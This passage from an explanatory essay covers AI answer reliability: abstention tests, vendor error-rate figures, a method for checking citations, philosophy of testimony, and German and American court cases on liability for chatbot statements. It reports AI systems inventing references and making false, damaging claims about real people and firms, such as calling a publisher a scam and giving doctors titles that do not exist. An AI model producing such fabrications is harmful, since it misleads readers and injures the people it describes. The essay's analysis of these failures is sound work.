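The test had 50 questions, ten of which came with two sources that contradicted each other. The right response to those ten was to abstain, but the gate let through seven of the ten answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models had picked one source and kept to it. Hintsanen reports minimum scores of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 in these cases. Even these minimums give 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26)/3 = 0.54, just under the limit.

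Telling those two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. They then abstained on all ten conflicting questions, though each also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Adding the gate to the instruction didn't improve their results further, but it cut the older GPT-3.5's errors from three to two in 50.

The gate was more useful with GPT-3.5 in a second test, which asked 100 questions without providing any documents. With the instruction alone, the model answered 38, and the gate blocked every answer. But the test counted any answer as an error, even a true one, so a program that refused every question would have got a perfect score.

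### Fewer errors and fewer claims

Developers report falling error rates. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's safety and abilities released alongside it, compares two versions of the model with GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model they replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on each of three sets of prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

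The flagged conversations are a slightly unfair comparison because users flagged them for earlier models' mistakes, so a new model could do better on them without being more accurate in general. This is a minor concern for Sol, which improved by a similar amount on the other two sets. OpenAI chose all three sets to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. A language model with web access did the grading.

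A model can also lower its error rate by attempting less. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, shows both the share of claims that were wrong and the number that were right.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
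| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Assuming every claim was either right or wrong, GPT-4o made about one wrong claim per response and standard GPT-5 made about 0.6, or 0.4 fewer. GPT-5 also made 0.9 fewer correct claims per response. The tradeoff was better for GPT-5 Thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones.

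More citations leave fewer claims without a source, but they take longer to check. At a minute per link, a reader would need 13 minutes to check an overview with 13 claims and a link for each, though the overview was supposed to save time. Showing the exact passage eases this problem more than the other remedies do, because it cuts the time per link.

### Checking an answer with three citations

Here is an invented answer about the Marley museum. Its first two sources are real, and the third is the made-up article used earlier to show how a model invents a reference.

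| Sentence | Source given |
|---|---|
| The museum at 56 Hope Road opened on 11 May 1986. | Link to the Daily Gleaner's front page of 12 May 1986 |
| Rita Marley converted the house that year. | Link to the travel blog Adventures From Elle |
| By 2014 it had more visitors than any other museum in Kingston. | Campbell and Brown, "From private home to national shrine", *Caribbean Quarterly* 60(3), with no link |

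The first step is to find out whether the assistant ran a search. Many products show a note or a list of pages when they search, and checking for these is much more reliable than asking the assistant. The two links suggest that it used a search for those sentences, while the article without a link may well have come from memory.

Next, the reader opens each source. The first two links work. For the third, the reader searches for the full title in quotation marks and, when nothing turns up, checks the journal's table of contents for that issue. The article isn't there. A Google Scholar entry wouldn't prove it exists, since some invented works have one. The sentence about visitor numbers could still be true, but the reader now has no evidence for it and should drop it or look for another source.

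The next step is to find the passage. On an ordinary web page, the browser's search function is the quickest way, and names and numbers make the best search terms. Searching the blog for "1986" finds no opening date, but the page may word the fact differently, so the reader can also try "museum" or "Rita". The newspaper page is an image, which the browser may be unable to search, so the reader has to look for the photograph and read its caption.

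A reader can check the answer by comparing it with the sources' wording, paying attention to who did what, when, and according to whom. The caption describes the prime minister cutting the ribbon the day before, which supports the first sentence. The blog supports the second sentence's claim that Rita Marley converted the house but contradicts the year, dating the conversion to six years after 1981.

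The two sources now seem to disagree, so the next step is to judge which was better placed to know. The newspaper printed a photograph of the event the next day, while the blogger was writing 31 years later. The newspaper's date alone settles the matter, because a paper from May 1986 can't show the opening of a museum that opened in 1987.

A final check is to look for a second source independent of the first. The museum's website and a 2015 newspaper article both repeat the "six years", but copying a phrase adds no evidence. A report in another newspaper from that week, or a government record of the prime minister's engagements, would be much stronger evidence.

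Someone writing a pub quiz can stop after reading the caption, which takes a minute or two. A quick check is enough when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct, and the source was close to the event. A guidebook writer should go through every step, because other writers will copy the date. Someone about to take a drug, file a brief or spend a lot of money should check every claim the decision depends on, and ask a professional about anything they can't settle from written sources.

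The first claims to check in a long report are those that would change the decision if they were wrong. Scholarly references without links are also worth checking early, because searching for a title takes seconds. Unsupported claims tend to occur together, so one invented reference is a good reason to check all the others.

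## Whether a model can give testimony, and who answers for what it says

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Philosophers call it testimony when someone learns something because another person says so, as when a reader learns from the Daily Gleaner that the Marley museum opened in May 1986. Reading 31 degrees on a thermometer outside the museum is learning from an instrument. The thermometer can be accurate or inaccurate, but it can't vouch for its reading or apologise for a mistake, as a newspaper can.

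An AI assistant is hard to classify as either a witness or an instrument. It answers in sentences, as a witness does, but it is a manufactured product with a measurable error rate, like a thermometer.

### When it is reasonable to believe someone

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, think a listener needs independent evidence that a speaker is likely to be right. That evidence comes from ordinary experience, such as having checked the speaker's earlier statements, so testimony "reduces" to perception, memory and inference. Their best argument is that people lie and make mistakes, so believing them without such evidence is gullible. The usual reply is that nobody has enough of this evidence. Children believe thousands of statements before they can check any, and adults usually check one newspaper report by reading another.

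Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, treat testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like eyesight. They hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt, which explains how children come to know anything. Critics reply that this rule excuses gullibility. The rule is also harder to apply to language models, because Reid thought people are naturally inclined to tell the truth, and a model has no such inclination unless training gives it one. Clark and colleagues suggest that readers who accept an assistant's uncited answer are probably following the non-reductionist rule. They may well be right, but that wouldn't settle whether readers are justified in following it.

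On the assurance view, which Richard Moran and others developed, a speaker who tells someone something not only supplies evidence but also takes responsibility for its truth, so the listener can complain if it turns out to be false. The best argument for this view is that it explains how telling someone something differs from revealing it by accident. A man who mutters in his sleep that he robbed a bank gives his wife evidence, but he hasn't told her anything. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the view, replies that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. An eavesdropper gets no assurance from the speaker but can have as much reason as the intended listener to believe what was said.

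### Where a language model fits

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), Billy Wheeler argues that some robots can testify, because people trust them as they trust speakers. Believing a speaker takes trust because the speaker could deceive, whereas nobody worries that a sundial is trying to fool them. Since engineers can build robots that deceive, Wheeler counts those robots as testifiers. One reply is that the engineer is the deceiver, just as a shopkeeper who rigs a set of scales is the one deceiving customers. This reply is weaker for a language model, which can write something misleading that no engineer chose.

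Others think a model is more like a fuel gauge, and that only its track record matters. This view has the advantage of avoiding arguments about whether a model has beliefs, since a driver only needs to know how often the gauge is wrong. But a fuel gauge measures one thing, while a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its reliability varies with the topic, the wording and whether it searches. The petrol also moves the gauge directly, whereas a model's date for the museum comes from what people wrote about the museum, so the model can repeat their mistakes.

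In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the liar to keep track of the truth. They argue that developers design models to produce text that looks like human writing, and that the same process generates true and false statements. They therefore dislike the word "hallucination", which suggests that a system that normally perceives facts has misperceived one.

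Their description fits a base model well but a finished assistant less well, because developers also train assistants to give correct answers, and researchers have found signals inside models that separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. A thermometer is useful without any concern for truth because its makers built it to follow the temperature, and the makers of assistants have partly done the equivalent.

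Chirag Shah and Emily Bender have a different objection, which would apply even to a very accurate model. In *Situating Search* (2022), they argue that a system that synthesises an answer removes the context people need to judge information, such as who wrote each page and why. A list of results for the Marley museum shows that a newspaper and a travel blog disagree, but a paragraph that just gives 1987 leaves out the disagreement. Links can restore much of this context, but only for the few people who open them.

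In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes two standards for a justified belief. Reliabilists consider a belief justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. Internalists also expect the believer to be able to give the reasons for it. Hila argues that models come close to the first standard but fail the second, because they pass on information whose reasons people worked out earlier. Hila worries mostly that readers who get dependable answers without effort will have less incentive to understand them, and may become worse at their jobs and at their duties as citizens.

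People often rely on human experts, as they do on models, without understanding the basis for their claims. Few people who believe that the earth is 4.5 billion years old could explain how geologists dated it. Hila allows that such people can still be rational if they consistently assess how reliable their sources are. This standard is reasonable, but it is harder to meet when the reader can't identify the source.

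### A model that is right 95% of the time

A model could be right 95% of the time, give every answer in the same tone and be unable to trace any of them to a source.

| View | Verdict on one of its answers |
|---|---|
| Reductionist | The reader may believe it, given evidence that the model is usually right about such things |
| Non-reductionist | The reader may believe it unless there is a reason for doubt, if the model counts as a speaker at all |
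| Assurance | It may be good evidence, but nobody has told the reader anything |
| Wheeler | It is testimony if the model is capable of deception |
| Instrument | The reader should be about 95% confident |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | It is bullshit that is usually true |
| Shah and Bender | The reader can't judge it properly without seeing where it came from |
| Hila | It meets the reliabilist standard but doesn't give the reader reflective knowledge |

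Being unable to name the source of a fact doesn't seem to rule out knowing it. Most people couldn't say where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it would be odd to deny that they know it.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a model. Under the definition of knowledge as true belief, the model has to be confident of a true statement, accept everything that follows from it and believe nothing that contradicts it. A model would fail if it said in one answer that the museum opened in 1986 and in another that it opened six years after Marley's death, which was in 1981. Under the definition that requires justification, the justification might be a citation or the probability that a well-calibrated model gives the statement. If the probability is enough, the model could know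 when the museum opened without being able to name a source.

However, the 95% is an average, which can mislead the reader. Suppose nine questions in ten are about familiar subjects, on which the model is right 99% of the time, and the rest are about obscure ones, on which it is right 59% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. Someone who asks about a small local museum should have 59% confidence in the answer, but nothing in the answer shows this.

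A missing source also makes it harder to combine the answer with other evidence. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and a friend who is also right 95% of the time agrees with the model. If the two err independently, the chance that they are right is

0.95² ÷ (0.95² + 0.05²) = 99.7%.

If the friend was just repeating the web page that the model learned the answer from, the chance is still 95%. A reader who can't find out where the model's answer came from doesn't know which figure applies. This is a good reason to want a source even from a very accurate model.

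The instrument view is the most useful for deciding whether to believe an answer, provided that the model's track record is on questions of the same kind. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the assurance view better explains what is missing, which is someone responsible for it. A company can accept that responsibility even if its model can't, and a court can impose it.

### The company's own statement or a report of other people's

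A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, but a search engine that links to the newspaper usually isn't. In Germany, the search engine becomes liable only if someone alerts it to an obvious violation and it fails to act. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. Google's AI Overviews rewrite other people's pages, so courts have to decide whether the result is Google's own statement.

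LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided that it was. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, didn't mention the publisher.

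On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges pointed out that the overview had its own wording and structure and connected companies that none of the linked pages connected. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the text with those pages. German courts have not imposed broad duties on search engines to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search, but people can navigate it without an AI Overview.

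Google argued that readers know AI answers need checking and could use the links to do it. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Studies of how rarely people click suggest the judges were right that some readers don't go past the overview.

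The court's best argument is that if Google isn't responsible for a false claim that appears in none of the linked pages, nobody is. The publisher harmed by the claim can't sue the people who wrote those pages, because they never made it. Such claims aren't rare, as the audit by Xu and colleagues showed, though most presumably harm nobody's reputation.

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled in Google's favour in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its branded scents. The court held that Google hadn't itself used the trademarks, because it neither steered the text's content nor gave the impression that the text was part of its own commercial communication.

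SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the two rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The perfume answers stayed close to the linked pages, while the answer about the publisher went well beyond them. Trademark cases also depend on a narrower question, which is whether a company used the sign to promote its own business.

The courts reached compatible outcomes, but their descriptions of Google's control are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* agrees with the Munich court on this point, because Google picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured. Google controls the system, although nobody at the company chooses the individual sentences.

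The higher regional court in Hamm had dealt with this gap between controlling a system and choosing its words on 12 May, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had described the two doctors who run it, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed any specialist training, and two other titles that the chatbot gave them don't exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had been given only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claim about the two men. (The website had advertised that some employed doctors held a similar title, so the chatbot may have transferred it to their bosses.)

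The judges held that the answers were the clinic's own conduct. After the association complained, the clinic had stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a word filter, which showed that it had enough control. It didn't matter that no person had approved each answer or that nobody could trace how the chatbot produced it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the ruling consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision, in which a British Columbia tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

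### The American cases

The best-known American case went the other way. In 2023 ChatGPT told Fred Riehl, a journalist, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl quickly established that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings he had seen and the documents he already had. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no damage.

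The contrast with Munich comes partly from what the claimants had to prove. The German publishers wanted an order to stop, which doesn't require fault, whereas Walters wanted damages. The courts also considered different readers. Riehl was a sceptical journalist who had asked for the answer, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary person who sees an overview whose text doesn't warn that it may be unreliable.

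An American court may soon look at the question more closely. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Delaware judge Meghan Adams let Robby Starbuck's case against Google proceed on 24 July. He alleges that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Adams relied on ordinary defamation law at this early stage and left the new questions about AI for later.

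One of those questions is whether a chatbot can be a witness about itself. Starbuck alleges, based on the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model. Before the two sides had exchanged evidence, Adams declined to rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming", but she was deciding only whether the case could continue. At trial the claim should need much better support, because a model's account of its own workings can be as unreliable as its account of where a fact came from.

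Google faces suits over AI Overviews in the United States too. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an overview contained the claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. No ruling on liability seems to have been reported.

### What is settled in late 2026

Very little is settled. Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich injunction and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. The Hamm ruling wasn't final in June either, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). No appeal decision appears to have been reported in either case.

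Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, nevertheless sees German courts converging. Besides Munich and Hamm, he cites two rulings from September 2025. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too strong while the main rulings can still be appealed, and he doesn't mention the Berlin decision.

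Even if the Munich reasoning survives, it mainly protects the people and companies that an AI answer describes. A reader who gets the wrong year for a museum has no claim for defamation, because the error damages nobody's reputation. Consumer law protects readers more directly, as in Hamm, but the rule applied there covers what businesses tell customers to sell something. A lawyer who files an invented case still has to answer to the judge for it, and readers will complain to the guidebook writer who prints the wrong year, 1987.
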